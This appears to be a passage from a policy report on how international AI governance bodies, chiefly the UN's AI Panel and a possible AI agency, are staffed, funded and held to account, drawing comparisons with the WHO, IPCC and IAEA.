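The Omidyar Network has its own views on how to govern AI. Anamitra Deb, one of its managing directors, co-wrote *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, whose title states its argument. That doesn't make the network a worse donor than Germany or Japan, which have AI policies and AI industries. The network has also given grants to Tech Policy Press, which published Tucker and colleagues' criticism and disclosed the grants in an editor's note under the article. Ties like these are hard to avoid in a field with so few funders, which is a good reason to publish their size.

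### Members with company jobs

Four of the 40 members of the UN's AI panel work mainly for big American technology companies, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026). They include Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft (Dawn, *UN unveils independent panel on AI*, 2026). The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta, as well as a managing director at Sberbank, a large Russian bank, and a co-founder of Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company. Counting companies outside the United States, at least six members have a post in industry.

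There is a decent case for including the six. Companies build the most capable AI systems, and a panel without anyone who has worked on those systems would understand them less well. The six also can't outvote the other 34 members.

But the Panel tries to work by consensus, so anyone who objects to a finding can push for softer wording, which gives a minority more influence than its votes would. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who is the other co-chair, told the Assembly that a group of 40 builds "toward the center", and that the report was therefore "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". According to Bengio, members agreed in Madrid that nobody would have a veto. Each could refuse to sign off at the end, and the report would record the disagreement, but nobody did. The members may really have agreed, or they may have already negotiated away whatever would have divided them.

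A Panel member employed by an AI company helps write the assessment, whereas invited specialists at the WHO's cancer agency may speak but not take part in the evaluation.

At the June meeting the European Union asked what the Panel does in practice about conflicts of interest, given its members' ties to technology companies. Ressa listed continuing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff and strict limits on who can see documents and attend meetings. Those measures should help keep members' employers out of the Panel's discussions, but she didn't mention any rule requiring a Meta employee to sit out discussions of Meta.

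The concerns extend beyond companies. When the Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) made a more serious allegation in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed AI companies it has assessed. No other outlet appears to have confirmed this. Even if the UN admitted that conflicts exist, that would not show that they had affected the report, because the resolution assumes that some members will have conflicts to disclose. Published declarations would let outsiders check such claims.

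### Independence from companies, states and the UN

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks that created the Panel, said governments easily agreed that it should be independent of technology companies. Industry pays for much AI research, which steers the field towards commercial uses, and governments wanted at least one body free of that influence. Oweke doubts that they have succeeded, because some of the Panel's members work for companies.

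Governments disagreed about how far the Panel should be protected from their own influence. Developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance on administration and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides had a point, since a government can easily ignore a panel if it has no part in the work, but can spoil the work if its part is too large.

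The result was a resolution that Oweke calls vague. At the UN's panels on climate change and biodiversity, all member states jointly decide the rules on conflicts of interest, decision-making and the approval of reports. The AI Panel has to write such rules itself, and its co-chairs and vice-chairs then administer them. This gives the Panel a lot of independence, but it also means that its members write the conflict-of-interest rules that would bind them.

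Oweke reports that governments also wanted to limit the UN to administrative help, because its agencies fight over who should handle AI now that donors' contributions are shrinking, lobby governments for mandates, and interpret the rules to suit themselves. Governments did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, and preferred a working group that draws on many agencies. This is the account of a negotiator for one side, but the final text does name the working group and not the office.

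In practice the office coordinates the secretariat. Nine of the 21 staff named in the July report come from it, including everyone responsible for coordination, fundraising and communications. The office also helped to choose the members. Secretary-General Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the office had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. Both agencies also supply secretariat staff.

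The UN has some safeguards against its own influence on the Panel. The UN's university employs the three people who help with editing and drafting, but they report to the Panel on content. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work, and the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings.

### To whom the Panel answers

The General Assembly can hold the Panel to account in three ways. It appoints the members, though Guterres nominated only 40 people for the first 40 seats. It can question the co-chairs up to twice a year. It may also reconsider the Panel's terms of reference at its 2027–28 session, before the first members finish their three years.

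At the June meeting, delegates had three minutes each to question the Panel, or five if they spoke for a group, and most spent some of that time on thanks. The EU and the United Kingdom asked good questions about methods and disagreements. The co-chairs answered several in general terms and invited written questions on the rest. India and Russia both insisted that the Panel stay within its mandate, which showed that states can object to its choice of subjects even if they can't edit its reports.

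The reconsideration in 2027–28 is a much stronger form of control. Under the final text, the Assembly may decide on "the continuation of the terms of reference", whereas the June draft provided only for a review of the Panel. A body that might not be renewed has a reason to avoid annoying the governments that will decide, and any effect on its reports would be hard to see.

Members have formally promised not to take instructions from governments or anyone else. The resolution has no procedure for removing a member who breaks that promise.

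### The critics' remedies

Tucker and colleagues proposed that the Panel publish its method for reaching conclusions, keep public records of how it writes its reports, and show where members disagree instead of presenting a smooth consensus. They also wanted full declarations of interests and funding, with a standing committee that could make members step aside. They wanted donors to pay into a common pool, and the UN to separate the scientific work from a secretariat whose office has policy aims of its own.

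The fourth proposal is the most urgent and the cheapest. The European Medicines Agency already publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, and the WHO discloses its experts' interests before meetings. The climate panel keeps declarations confidential and has a committee review them.

Pooling is a good idea, but it may not change much yet. Tucker and colleagues contrast it with "earmarked national donations", but they also say that nobody has published the conditions on the four gifts, which may already be flexible. A pool also wouldn't help if one donor supplied most of it, since that donor could still threaten to leave.

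Some of Tucker and colleagues' criticism is less convincing. They wrote that it was unclear whether governments filter the Panel's reports, as they do with the climate panel's summaries, or whether the Panel sets its own agenda. The July report states that the Panel had full discretion over its content, and Bengio told the Assembly that the members themselves had chosen the subjects of their seven working groups, though how they ranked the topics remains unexplained. Tucker and colleagues also noticed that the report's emphasis on the most advanced systems and on catastrophic risk matches the research of some of the Panel's best-known members. That could be bias, but that research could also be why these members became well known.

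Their best point may be that the Panel relied heavily on figures from AI companies and people close to them, even after warning that these companies carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. As with the WHO and China in early 2020, more money would not solve this problem, because the Panel has no right to inspect a company.

### The American vote

Euronews (2026) reported on 13 February that the Assembly had appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote.

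The Panel has no authority over anybody. It can't even recommend a policy, and Bengio told the Assembly that it would quickly become politicised if it tried. The United States objected to ceding authority over AI to an international body, but the text doesn't support that fear, as with the claim that the WHO could order lockdowns. A more reasonable objection is that the Panel is a first step and that its reports will create pressure for rules the United States doesn't want, as many of the Panel's supporters hope.

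In August 2025, by contrast, the Assembly had created the Panel without a vote. The same American administration was in office on both occasions, so a change of government can't explain the difference, though it does for the amended health rules. Opposition to the Panel was also narrower than opposition to the WHO. Israel and Argentina, which later joined the United States in voting against the UN's declaration on pandemics, did not vote against the Panel.

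American opposition costs the Panel little money directly, because the United States is not among its donors. This is an advantage of relying on gifts. If the Panel had needed new dues, its opponents could have fought it in the budget talks, and it might not have started work within weeks of its appointment. But the Panel still borrows staff from the UN, which is short of cash, so unpaid dues can hurt it indirectly.

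The loss of cooperation would matter more. By the Panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Two American academics sit on the Panel in a personal capacity, but they can't give it access to their country's laboratories.

### The fund, the commission and Guterres's last call

Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI, which would rely on gifts and has a target of $3 billion, to help developing countries build capacity. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that he announced it among several new initiatives at the July Dialogue.

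The target is ambitious, at about 70% of the WHO's base budget for 2026–27 and well above what the WHO raised in the first months of its investment round. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, criticized the fund, arguing that the UN's plans would strengthen the concentration the Panel had warned about. Gifts in kind could have this effect. A company that gives a poor country free access to its models does some good, but it also gains customers who may find it hard to leave. The risk depends on the conditions that donors attach, which the fund's founders could still limit.

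Companies have a more direct role in the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN and the ITU convened. It was due to meet for the first time in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. Its co-chairs are Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, and Paul Kagame, president of Rwanda. Common Dreams, citing Axios, reported that the members include Andy Jassy of Amazon, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the president of Estonia and the head of the ITU.

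The commission is separate from the Panel and doesn't write the Panel's reports. If the UN wants companies to change what they do, it has to talk to them, and an open commission is a better place for that than private meetings. But the two bodies are easy to confuse, and the ITU helps to run both. Governments took care to keep companies from steering the Panel, and within a few months the UN had given some of the same companies seats on the commission.

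According to Al Jazeera, Guterres went further on 23 November 2026 and called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight. He is about to leave office, so his successor will have to pursue it. Governments would need to decide who does the overseeing and who pays, and the Panel's two clauses on money offer little guidance. A body that checks on powerful companies all year could not rely on borrowed staff and four donors, as a body that writes one report a year can.

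### Which of the WHO's patterns have appeared?

The UN's AI bodies already depend on gifts, and they reached that point much faster than the WHO did. As at the WHO, the donors are few and rich. The Panel, which warns about the concentration of AI in a few wealthy countries, relies on money from three wealthy governments and a fund built on a technology fortune. UN agencies compete for donors to their AI work, as teams inside the WHO do for health. The largest payer of dues opposes the work, partly on grounds of sovereignty that the text doesn't support.

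There is no evidence yet for other fears: that a donor has earmarked money for a topic, that a company has softened a finding through an employee, or that members have avoided a subject to keep a funder happy. The Panel has published only one main report, so such evidence has had little chance to appear, and it would be hard to find because information on amounts, conditions and interests is missing.

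Earmarking is most likely to begin with the short thematic briefs, because a donor can easily pay for one and not another. In June the EU suggested nine subjects for them, including the environment and the effects of AI on children. Ressa said that the Panel had discussed briefs on both. These are obvious subjects, and the Panel may well have thought of them on its own. But Germany and Spain are EU members as well as donors. If the subjects that donors suggest get briefs while those that Nepal or Uganda suggest do not, the Panel will have the WHO's problem with priorities too.

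## How should an international AI agency be funded?

An international AI agency that inspects companies or judges governments should run mainly on dues set by the ordinary UN scale. Voluntary gifts are better suited to side projects than to inspections. The agency should also keep enough in reserve to survive two years without its largest payer. It would depend on the governments it most needed to judge if it charged countries according to how much AI they have, even though that sounds fairer. AI companies could pay part of the cost if governments fixed the amount and made it compulsory.

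### What an agency would cost

Justin Curl's *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (2024) estimates the cost of such a body from the budgets of 20 existing international organisations. It sorts them by function, because a body that writes reports needs far less money than one that buys computers.

| Function | Estimated cost a year |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5–50 million |
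| Coordinating policy | $50–500 million |
| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million |
| Managing systemic risks and responding to crises | $100 million–$1 billion |
| Joint research | $1–10 billion |
| Sharing AI's benefits | $1–10 billion |

These estimates are rough: the top of each range is ten times the bottom, and they are based on organisations that mostly do something other than AI. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is at the cheap end, with volunteer scientists who review research for about $10 million a year. Its costs have barely changed since Curl wrote. According to IPCC (2026), it expected to spend 8.8 million Swiss francs in 2026, a little over $10 million. Curl expects an AI version to cost more because AI changes too fast for a report every five to seven years, and the IPCC's volunteers already find their workload exhausting.

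The Global Fund for AI that Guterres proposed in July 2026 belongs in the bottom row. If its $3 billion target had to last three years, the fund would be at the low end of Curl's range.

Joint research is the hardest function to price. Curl doubted that governments could match companies that planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Research limited to AI's risks would be cheaper, since testing an existing model takes far less computing power than training a new one.

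Curl thinks politics is a bigger obstacle than money for an agency that enforces standards. He asks why a country would defer to an international agency when it and a few allies could set standards themselves and control exports of AI hardware. This affects funding too, because the countries that least need an agency could most easily pay for it.

Curl also complained that proposals for an AI agency tend to ignore funding. Two later texts do address it, and the bodies they describe would rely on donations: the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on the UN AI Panel, and the essay that Anamitra Deb of the Omidyar Network co-wrote, which urges philanthropists to create an interim institution.

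### Five principles

Curl drew five principles from the organisations he reviewed:

1. Dues should follow a measure that aligns members' interests with the agency's, so that those who gain more pay more.
2. The agency should be flexible with members that can't pay and able to penalise members that won't.
3. It should be able to do its core work if every gift stopped.
4. It should have formal rules for earmarked gifts.
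5. It should cover some of its costs by selling services.

CERN, the European physics laboratory, set a good precedent for the second principle. During its debt crisis in 2011, Greece couldn't pay its CERN dues without making deep cuts to its own research institutes, so CERN suspended the payments and let Greece stay. For members that can pay but refuse, Curl suggests withholding benefits such as the agency's reports, model evaluations, computing power or emergency help.

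Such penalties would mostly hurt countries that need the agency. A government with leading AI companies can have models tested at home and may not miss the agency's reports. Withholding emergency help could also harm members that had paid, if an AI-driven cyberattack spread to them from the country in arrears.

Curl's third principle matters most, but it doesn't go far enough. He supports it with the claim that the WHO delayed declaring the COVID-19 emergency for fear of losing Chinese gifts, which is a weak example because China gave so little. The American exit is a better example because it took away dues as well as gifts. An agency should therefore be able to do its core work without its largest funder, whether that funder's money comes as dues or gifts.

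### Why earmarking is riskier for an AI agency

Daugirdas argued in 2021 that earmarked gifts are especially dangerous when an agency sets standards or judges its member states. A donor may want standards that protect its own industries, and other governments will trust the standards less if they even suspect this. Staff who judge member states may hold back criticism to avoid losing a gift.

The WHO sets many standards but has mostly avoided judging its members in public. Its reports on how well states comply with the International Health Regulations pooled the data and did not name countries. An AI agency could hardly avoid judging its members, because finding that a company had released a dangerous model would also imply criticism of the government that allowed the release.

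Daugirdas gives the example of the UN's 2016 annual list of armed forces that commit grave violations against children, which included the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen. Saudi Arabia threatened to stop funding UN counterterrorism and relief programmes unless Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon took the coalition off the list. Ban removed it and explained publicly that millions of other children would suffer if countries stopped funding UN programmes.

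The threat concerned money for other programmes, so paying for the list from dues would not have protected it. This is a problem for Curl's suggestion that an AI agency can accept gifts for its peripheral work. If an agency paid its inspectors from dues but relied on one government's gifts to train officials in poor countries, that government could threaten to stop funding the training in order to influence an inspection. It would be safest to leave expensive aid programmes to a separate body.

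An agency can rely on voluntary contributions and still speak out. The UN's human rights office got 63% of its $179 million budget for 2019 from such contributions, and its head still criticised governments frequently. The UN's counter-terrorism office is a more worrying case, because Qatar and Saudi Arabia supplied over 80% of its budget and commentators linked this to its reluctance to address abuses by governments fighting terrorism. Daugirdas thinks voluntary funding is more likely to inhibit an agency when it comes from fewer donors.

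### Rules for gifts

Daugirdas suggests that an organisation could require a minimum number of donors for each project, cap the share that any one donor supplies, and list the conditions it won't accept. She offers these as options because agencies disclose too little about their current practice for anyone to draft exact rules.

Curl adopts all three but changes the last into a list of conditions that an agency will accept. He would allow a donor to reserve money for vaccines, for example, but perhaps not for vaccines made in the donor's own country. This is an improvement because members must approve any new condition before donors can use it, whereas a list of banned conditions allows anything its drafters didn't think of. Donors to an AI agency might well invent new conditions, such as early access to test results or a say in which models the agency tests.

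A cap on each donor's share of funding can leave an agency with much less money. Suppose an agency wants $20 million for a testing programme. One government offers $15 million, and three others offer $1 million each. If no donor may provide more than 30% of the programme's funding, the agency can accept only about $1.3 million from the largest donor. It has to turn down the other $13.7 million, which leaves the programme with $4.3 million.

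If the agency could add $9 million from dues, it could accept $5.1 million from the large donor and run a $17.1 million programme. A cap therefore works best when dues already pay for much of the programme. An agency that depends on gifts will be tempted to make exceptions, and Daugirdas warns that exceptions tend to become normal.

She also suggests procedural rules, such as who must approve a gift and what the agency must disclose. She thinks disclosing a gift's conditions only to member states would probably change little, so the public should see them too. Even then, donors could make their demands informally. Strict rules might also send donors to agencies with looser ones, a real danger in AI because several UN agencies already compete for the same money.

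The WHO's rules forbid it to take money from companies for setting standards, but no similar rule applies to money from governments. An AI agency would need to restrict both, since a government with a large AI industry may care about a standard as much as the companies do.

### Six ways to raise the money

| Model | What decides each payment | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|
| Dues on the UN scale (WHO) | Mainly national income, with a floor and a ceiling | A member that refuses to pay; the largest owes 22% |
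| Dues based on activity (shipping and trade bodies) | Merchant fleet or share of trade | The members with the most activity |
| Dues that pay for inspections (nuclear agency) | Mainly national income | The largest payers, including some countries it inspects |
| Gifts (climate panel) | The donor's choice | Each donor, by not giving again |
| Fees for services (standards and telecoms bodies) | The price of the service | Customers, or governments that stop requiring the service |
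| Company payments (WHO influenza framework) | The company's type and capacity | Companies that refuse to pay, or governments that change the framework |

The International Maritime Organization charges its members according to the tonnage of their merchant fleets. Curl supports this approach because countries with more shipping have more to gain from the organization's work. But shipowners can register a ship almost anywhere, so Panama and Liberia pay far more than the size of their economies would suggest. Companies can't move a data centre as easily as they can re-register a ship, but they can choose where to build the next one.

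The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the body people most often cite as a model for enforcing AI standards. Its inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, and it pays for this "safeguards" work mainly from members' dues. A government can still withhold its dues, as the United States did in 1986, though it cut its payments to the IAEA by less than its payments to the WHO.

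The IAEA also has the advantage that its inspectors spend little of their time judging its largest funder, the United States. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the United States, as a nuclear-weapon state, to accept inspections, though the country allows some voluntarily. An AI agency would lack this advantage because its inspectors would have to do much of their work in the United States.

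The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) shows how funding can fall short when countries aren't required to contribute. In 2025 it spent CHF 6.9 million and received CHF 3.8 million, so its cash fell from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million. If contributions stay at that level and spending follows the budget, the IPCC expects to run out of money by the end of 2028, before it has finished its current round of reports. By the Bonn climate talks in mid-2026, it had received only 19% of that year's budget, according to the Pacific news service PINA.

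The panel could survive by meeting only online and no longer editing, translating or printing its reports. But most of its money helps delegates from developing countries and former communist economies attend meetings, so those delegates would probably lose the most. An AI panel in the same position might keep publishing while fewer and fewer countries took part.

Countries share the cost of the UN climate secretariat's core budget under an agreed scale, and by the end of 2025 the secretariat had received the full €74.1 million for 2024–25. Its separate fund for projects, which relies on gifts, had received only 60% of the €215.6 million it needed, UNFCCC reported. Some of those projects were fully funded, while others had received nothing.

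### A $200 million agency

Suppose an agency that enforces AI standards costs $200 million a year, which is within Curl's range and about a tenth of the WHO's yearly base budget. The effect of losing its largest payer would depend on how it raises the money.

On the UN scale, the United States would owe 22%, or $44 million, and China about 20%, or $40 million. If dues were based on computing power, the United States would owe 75%, or $150 million, and China 15%, or $30 million, using the UN AI Panel's figures for each country's share. All other countries would owe the remaining $20 million.

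The loss under gifts depends on how many donors the agency has, so the table gives three cases. In the first, donations are as widely spread as the WHO's were in 2024, when the largest government donor supplied about 16%. In the second, the agency has four donors, as the UN AI Panel did, and we assume they give equal amounts. In the third, two equal donors together supply 80%, roughly as at the UN's counter-terrorism office.

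| Funding | Largest payer's share | Yearly loss if it leaves | Money left | Reserve to cover two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dues on the UN scale | 22% | $44 million | $156 million | $88 million |
| Dues by computing power | 75% | $150 million | $50 million | $300 million |
| Gifts, spread as at the WHO | 16% | $31 million | $169 million | $63 million |
| Gifts, four equal donors | 25% | $50 million | $150 million | $100 million |
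| Gifts, two donors supplying 80% | 40% | $80 million | $120 million | $160 million |

Gifts from many donors look slightly safer than dues here. Daugirdas also notes that gifts can protect an agency when a member withholds its dues. But the WHO took decades to attract so many donors, and a new agency is more likely to start with a few.

The table also assumes that the agency can spend the remaining money as it likes. If donors have earmarked it, the agency may have plenty for one programme but be unable to pay the staff of another, as the WHO found in 2025.

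An agency that saved 5% of its budget each year would need almost nine years to build a reserve of $88 million, and 30 years to build one of $300 million. Founders could raise the money faster by asking each member for a one-off payment on joining. If dues followed the UN scale, a payment equal to 44% of each member's annual dues would raise $88 million. The United States would pay about $19 million, which the agency would keep if the country later left.

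A smaller reserve might be enough if the agency cut its spending while drawing on it. Cuts that closed half the gap by the second year would lower the reserve it needs from $88 million to $66 million. But shrinking an inspection agency because a powerful country had left would benefit anyone who wanted fewer inspections, so founders have a good reason to pay for the full reserve.

The reserve wouldn't protect the agency from the slow decline that the WHO suffered when members froze its dues. Founders could avoid this by adopting a rule that raises dues with inflation unless members vote against the increase.

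### Should dues follow computing power?

An international AI agency could reasonably base its members' dues on their computing power. The countries that develop the most powerful AI create most of the risk, and their companies earn most of the profits. Countries such as Ethiopia and Belize might fairly object to paying for inspections of laboratories in California.

Under the UN scale, the poorest countries would pay very little. A member on the minimum rate, such as Belize, would owe about $2,000 a year towards a $200 million budget. Middle-income countries would pay more, and some would object, but large and rich economies would still cover most of the cost.

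Dues based on computing power would also make the agency depend on the states it had to judge. It would get 90% of its money from the United States and China, where inspectors would do most of their work. On the UN scale, the two countries would supply 42%. If both left, the agency would keep $116 million, enough to carry on in some form, compared with $20 million under dues based on computing power.

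The dependence would be just as bad if the United States never joined, which seems quite possible after it voted against the UN AI Panel. China would have 60% of the members' computing power and so owe $120 million of the $200 million. No government worried about Chinese influence would accept that. On the UN scale, China would owe about $51 million.

Curl's first principle suits some kinds of agency better than others. It makes sense to charge a country with many researchers more for a joint laboratory, because it gains directly from the work. A country with many AI companies gains less directly from inspections, which also reassure other countries. It may see inspections as a burden, in which case higher dues give it another reason to stay out.

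Curl suggests a cap on each member's dues. With a cap of 22%, the United States and China would each owe $44 million, and the remaining members would owe $112 million, or 56%, although they have only 10% of the computing power. These dues are almost the same as under the UN scale, where China would owe $40 million and the others $116 million. A cap low enough to protect the agency therefore removes most of the reason to measure computing power.

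Dues based on computing power would make it harder to find out where the computing power is. An agency that monitors advanced AI needs accurate reports of large data centres, but governments could lower their bills by reporting fewer of them. Members would also argue over whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts as American. National income is easier to check, and governments have many other reasons to measure it.

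### What could companies pay?

Some organisations cover part of their costs through sales and fees. In 2023 the International Organization for Standardization got nearly a third of its revenue from royalties on the standards its members sell. The International Telecommunication Union planned to recover about a fifth of its 2024 budget through publication sales, filing fees and similar charges. An AI agency could sell its standards too, but this would put safety rules behind a paywall.

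Audit fees are a more promising source of funding. Curl proposes that member states require leading AI companies to pay the agency to audit them. He counts about 45 companies with the resources to build their own foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other AI products rely on. At $200,000 each, they would pay $9 million a year, which he rounds up to $10 million.

That is 18% of the cost of the cheapest enforcement agency in his range, under 2% of the cost of the most expensive, and 4.5% of a $200 million budget. But carrying out an audit might also cost roughly $200,000, in which case the fees would pay for the audits and leave nothing for research, crisis work or inspections of companies that refuse to cooperate.

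To cover its whole budget, the agency would have to charge the 45 companies an average of $4.4 million each. The largest could easily afford it. Curl notes that listed American companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with one financial reporting law, and AI companies have planned to spend hundreds of billions on data centres. A 0.2% levy would raise $200 million for every $100 billion of that spending.

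At that level the payment amounts to a tax on the industry, which an international agency can't collect by itself. Its members would have to pass laws to impose it, or the agency would have to offer something companies wanted enough to pay for.

### The influenza payments

The WHO already has a scheme of this kind. Its laboratory network monitors influenza and shares virus samples, which companies use to make vaccines, drugs and tests. In 2011 the World Health Assembly unanimously adopted a framework for sharing viruses that could cause a pandemic. Under it, companies that use the network are supposed to contribute a total of $28 million a year, according to the WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. The WHO sends out a questionnaire each year to identify who should pay, and sets each company's amount according to its type and capacity.

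The money pays for flu preparedness, pandemic response and running the framework. By the framework's fifteenth anniversary, companies had paid $350 million, which the WHO had used to support 86 countries, according to the WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. More than 100 companies and institutions have signed contracts under the framework, which together secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production for the WHO.

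If drug makers had paid the full $28 million every year since 2012, the total would be about $390–420 million, so the WHO seems to have collected between 83% and 90% of the full amount. In May 2025 it expected to collect only 77% of member countries' dues for 2024–25. This comparison makes drug makers look better than it should, because a single country caused most of the shortfall in dues, but they have still paid fairly reliably.

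Manufacturers have been less willing to accept that they must pay. WHO's *Monitoring and evaluation factsheet* describes the framework's yearly contribution as "to be paid by" manufacturers that use the network. But in a statement to the Assembly, IFPMA (2018), the international federation of drug companies, called the $142 million collected by then "voluntary donations", which would mean that companies could stop paying.

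IFPMA reported that, at the end of 2012, the WHO and the companies still hadn't settled how to calculate each company's share of the bill. Several vaccine makers nevertheless paid a total of more than $14 million, about half the present yearly amount. An AI agency would do better to settle its formula before it sends the first bill, especially since AI companies differ so much in size.

The drug companies have also taken a close interest in how the framework works. In 2017, IFPMA welcomed an external audit in its *WHO WHA 70 item 12.5 Review of the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, partly because the audit would provide "added incentives to contribute". In 2023, the companies strongly opposed a proposal to extend the framework to seasonal flu, according to IFPMA's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework (EB152)*.

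The latest dispute began in mid-November 2026, when the drug industry demanded an audit of the WHO's flu programme. The demand apparently came from the same federation that had welcomed an audit nine years earlier. International Health Policies' *IHP news 907* (2026), a newsletter from the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, reported it with heavy sarcasm, and its editor remarked that nobody would audit what Pfizer and others did during the pandemic.

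It is reasonable to ask what happened to $350 million, and a public agency should be able to answer. But the timing invites suspicion, because the question came days after negotiators finished another round of talks on the pandemic agreement's annex, in which compulsory company payments are a contested issue. The industry had raised "serious concerns" about such payments in IFPMA's *Statement 23 March 2026* (2026). Doubts about how the WHO spends the flu money would help the industry's case against compulsory payments, whether or not that was the purpose of asking.

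The pharmaceutical industry's main argument is that compulsory payments would discourage research. In July, IFPMA (2026) said that few vaccines and treatments for emerging diseases were in development and that payments would divert scarce resources from them. This is a serious concern for diseases like Ebola, where companies can expect few sales. The argument is much weaker for advanced AI, where companies already invest heavily and a levy would take a tiny fraction of that investment.

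### A levy and the risk of capture

The influenza framework is only a partial precedent for an AI levy. Drug companies need the WHO's network because it supplies them with virus samples. AI companies don't need anything comparable from an international agency, so governments would have to make payment a condition of selling AI in their countries.

The flu money also goes mostly to laboratories and preparedness, whereas an AI levy would help fund inspections of the companies that pay it. Drug regulators in the United States and Europe already charge the companies whose products they review, so this arrangement is workable, but it risks capture, in which the regulator starts to serve the industry it regulates.

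A compulsory levy on a company is safer than a gift from it, because the company can't lawfully stop paying when it dislikes a finding. It can still lobby for a lower rate or complain that it isn't getting value for money. Payment mainly gives companies a better claim to be heard. Refusing their money wouldn't end the pressure, because they also lobby agencies they don't fund, as the sugar industry did at the WHO.

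Renegotiating the levy every few years would give companies regular chances to bargain over inspections. Governments could avoid this by setting the amount in law and letting it rise with inflation. They should also collect the levy themselves, so that the agency's staff never have to ask a company for money.

A levy set as a percentage of AI spending would also create a conflict of interest. The agency's income would grow with the industry, so advising companies to slow down would mean arguing for a cut to its own budget. A fixed total, which the flu framework already uses, would avoid this. Governments could divide the total among companies by size, which would affect how much each company paid but not how much the agency received.

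A levy could also leave the agency more exposed to an American exit. Suppose the agency raised $150 million from UN-scale dues and $50 million from companies, an average of $1.1 million from each of Curl's 45 companies. If each country collected the levy on the computing power in its territory, an American exit would cost the agency $33 million in dues and $37.5 million in levy payments, or $70.5 million in total. If the agency raised the same $200 million from dues alone, it would lose $44 million.

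Member states could reduce this risk by charging every company that sells advanced AI in their markets, wherever it has its headquarters or data centres. American companies would then keep paying after their government left, and the agency would lose only the $33 million in dues. But the US government might forbid them to pay. The other members would then have to give up the money or shut the leading American models out of their markets, and few would choose to do without the models.

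## How should an international AI agency be held to account?

An international AI agency should answer to all its members on the same terms, however much they pay. The WHO's record suggests this won't happen by itself, because a donor can punish the WHO much more easily than the World Health Assembly can. The agency would also need clear consent to its powers, and giving it weak powers would be a poor substitute for that consent.

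### Payers and members

An agency has to account for its work to its funders and to all its members, including countries that pay almost nothing. Under a system of dues, these are the same group, because every member pays, and all of them receive the same accounts and audit. But when an agency accepts an earmarked gift, it also reports to the donor, on terms that the other members may never see.

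UN agencies try to prevent this with the "single audit principle", under which an agency's auditors examine its books for everyone and donors don't send their own. United Nations (2026), the agencies' joint reply to their inspectors, links the principle to the equality of member states and calls it binding regardless of what donors demand.

Even so, Miranda Hita (2025) found in *Review of donor-led assessments of United Nations system organizations*, a report for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, that donors' requests for oversight had kept growing since 2017. Some donors want direct access to financial documents, and some want to hear about suspected misconduct before anyone has investigated it. Some agreements let the donor freeze its money as soon as it learns of a suspicion, and some donors invite an agency's staff to report misconduct to them. Miranda Hita thinks the main reasons include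 the growing reliance on gifts, which strains oversight systems designed for dues.

Donors have a fair case for these checks, because a parliament that hears about fraud in a UN programme will blame its own ministry. But the other members learn very little from them. In the expanded version of Miranda Hita's report, agencies said they didn't share donors' requests about finances, risk or programme monitoring with their governing bodies. They shared a larger proportion of evaluations, but still only about a third.

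Miranda Hita recommended that agencies regularly tell their governing bodies about the main oversight conditions attached to gifts. The agencies only partially supported this. They complained that donors' conditions threatened their international character, but some also warned that comparing the conditions in public could encourage other donors to ask for more. That could happen, but without the comparison, members can't judge the threat, which the agencies themselves call serious. An AI agency should show its members the conditions on every gift before it accepts the money.

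### What the WHO's oversight can do

The WHO has plenty of oversight, but the people who receive the information often can't do much with it.

| Instrument | Who receives the information | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to donors | The donor that paid | Stop paying, or not renew the gift |
| Budget and gift data online | Anyone | Complain in public |
| Budget committee | A group of Executive Board members | Recommend action to the Board |
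| External audit | All member states | Question the Director-General and ask for changes |
| Emergency oversight committee | All member states, through the Director-General | Ask for changes, or simply note the report |

The WHO instructs staff to ask donors to rely on its audited accounts wherever possible, according to a procedure described in *Tracking Reports Due to Donors* (Stewart Pappas and Hogg, 2016). If a donor insists on its own report, the WHO records a due date and sends staff quarterly reminders. Its system showed many reports as overdue, but staff had sent some of them without recording it. The WHO rejected a 2017 recommendation to include the cost of donor reports in its agreements, according to Miranda Hita. The WHO may therefore be paying for these reports with other money.

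The WHO gives the public a lot of data but no power to act on it. It publishes reports on its budget, staffing, procurement and risks on one web portal. Its *Internal Audit Dashboard* showed 16 high-risk audit recommendations open and overdue in June 2026, and the WHO deserves credit for publishing that. Its yearly list of gifts is less helpful. As Daugirdas pointed out, the list includes donors and amounts but not the conditions attached to the gifts, so outsiders can't tell whether a WHO standard depended on one donor's money.

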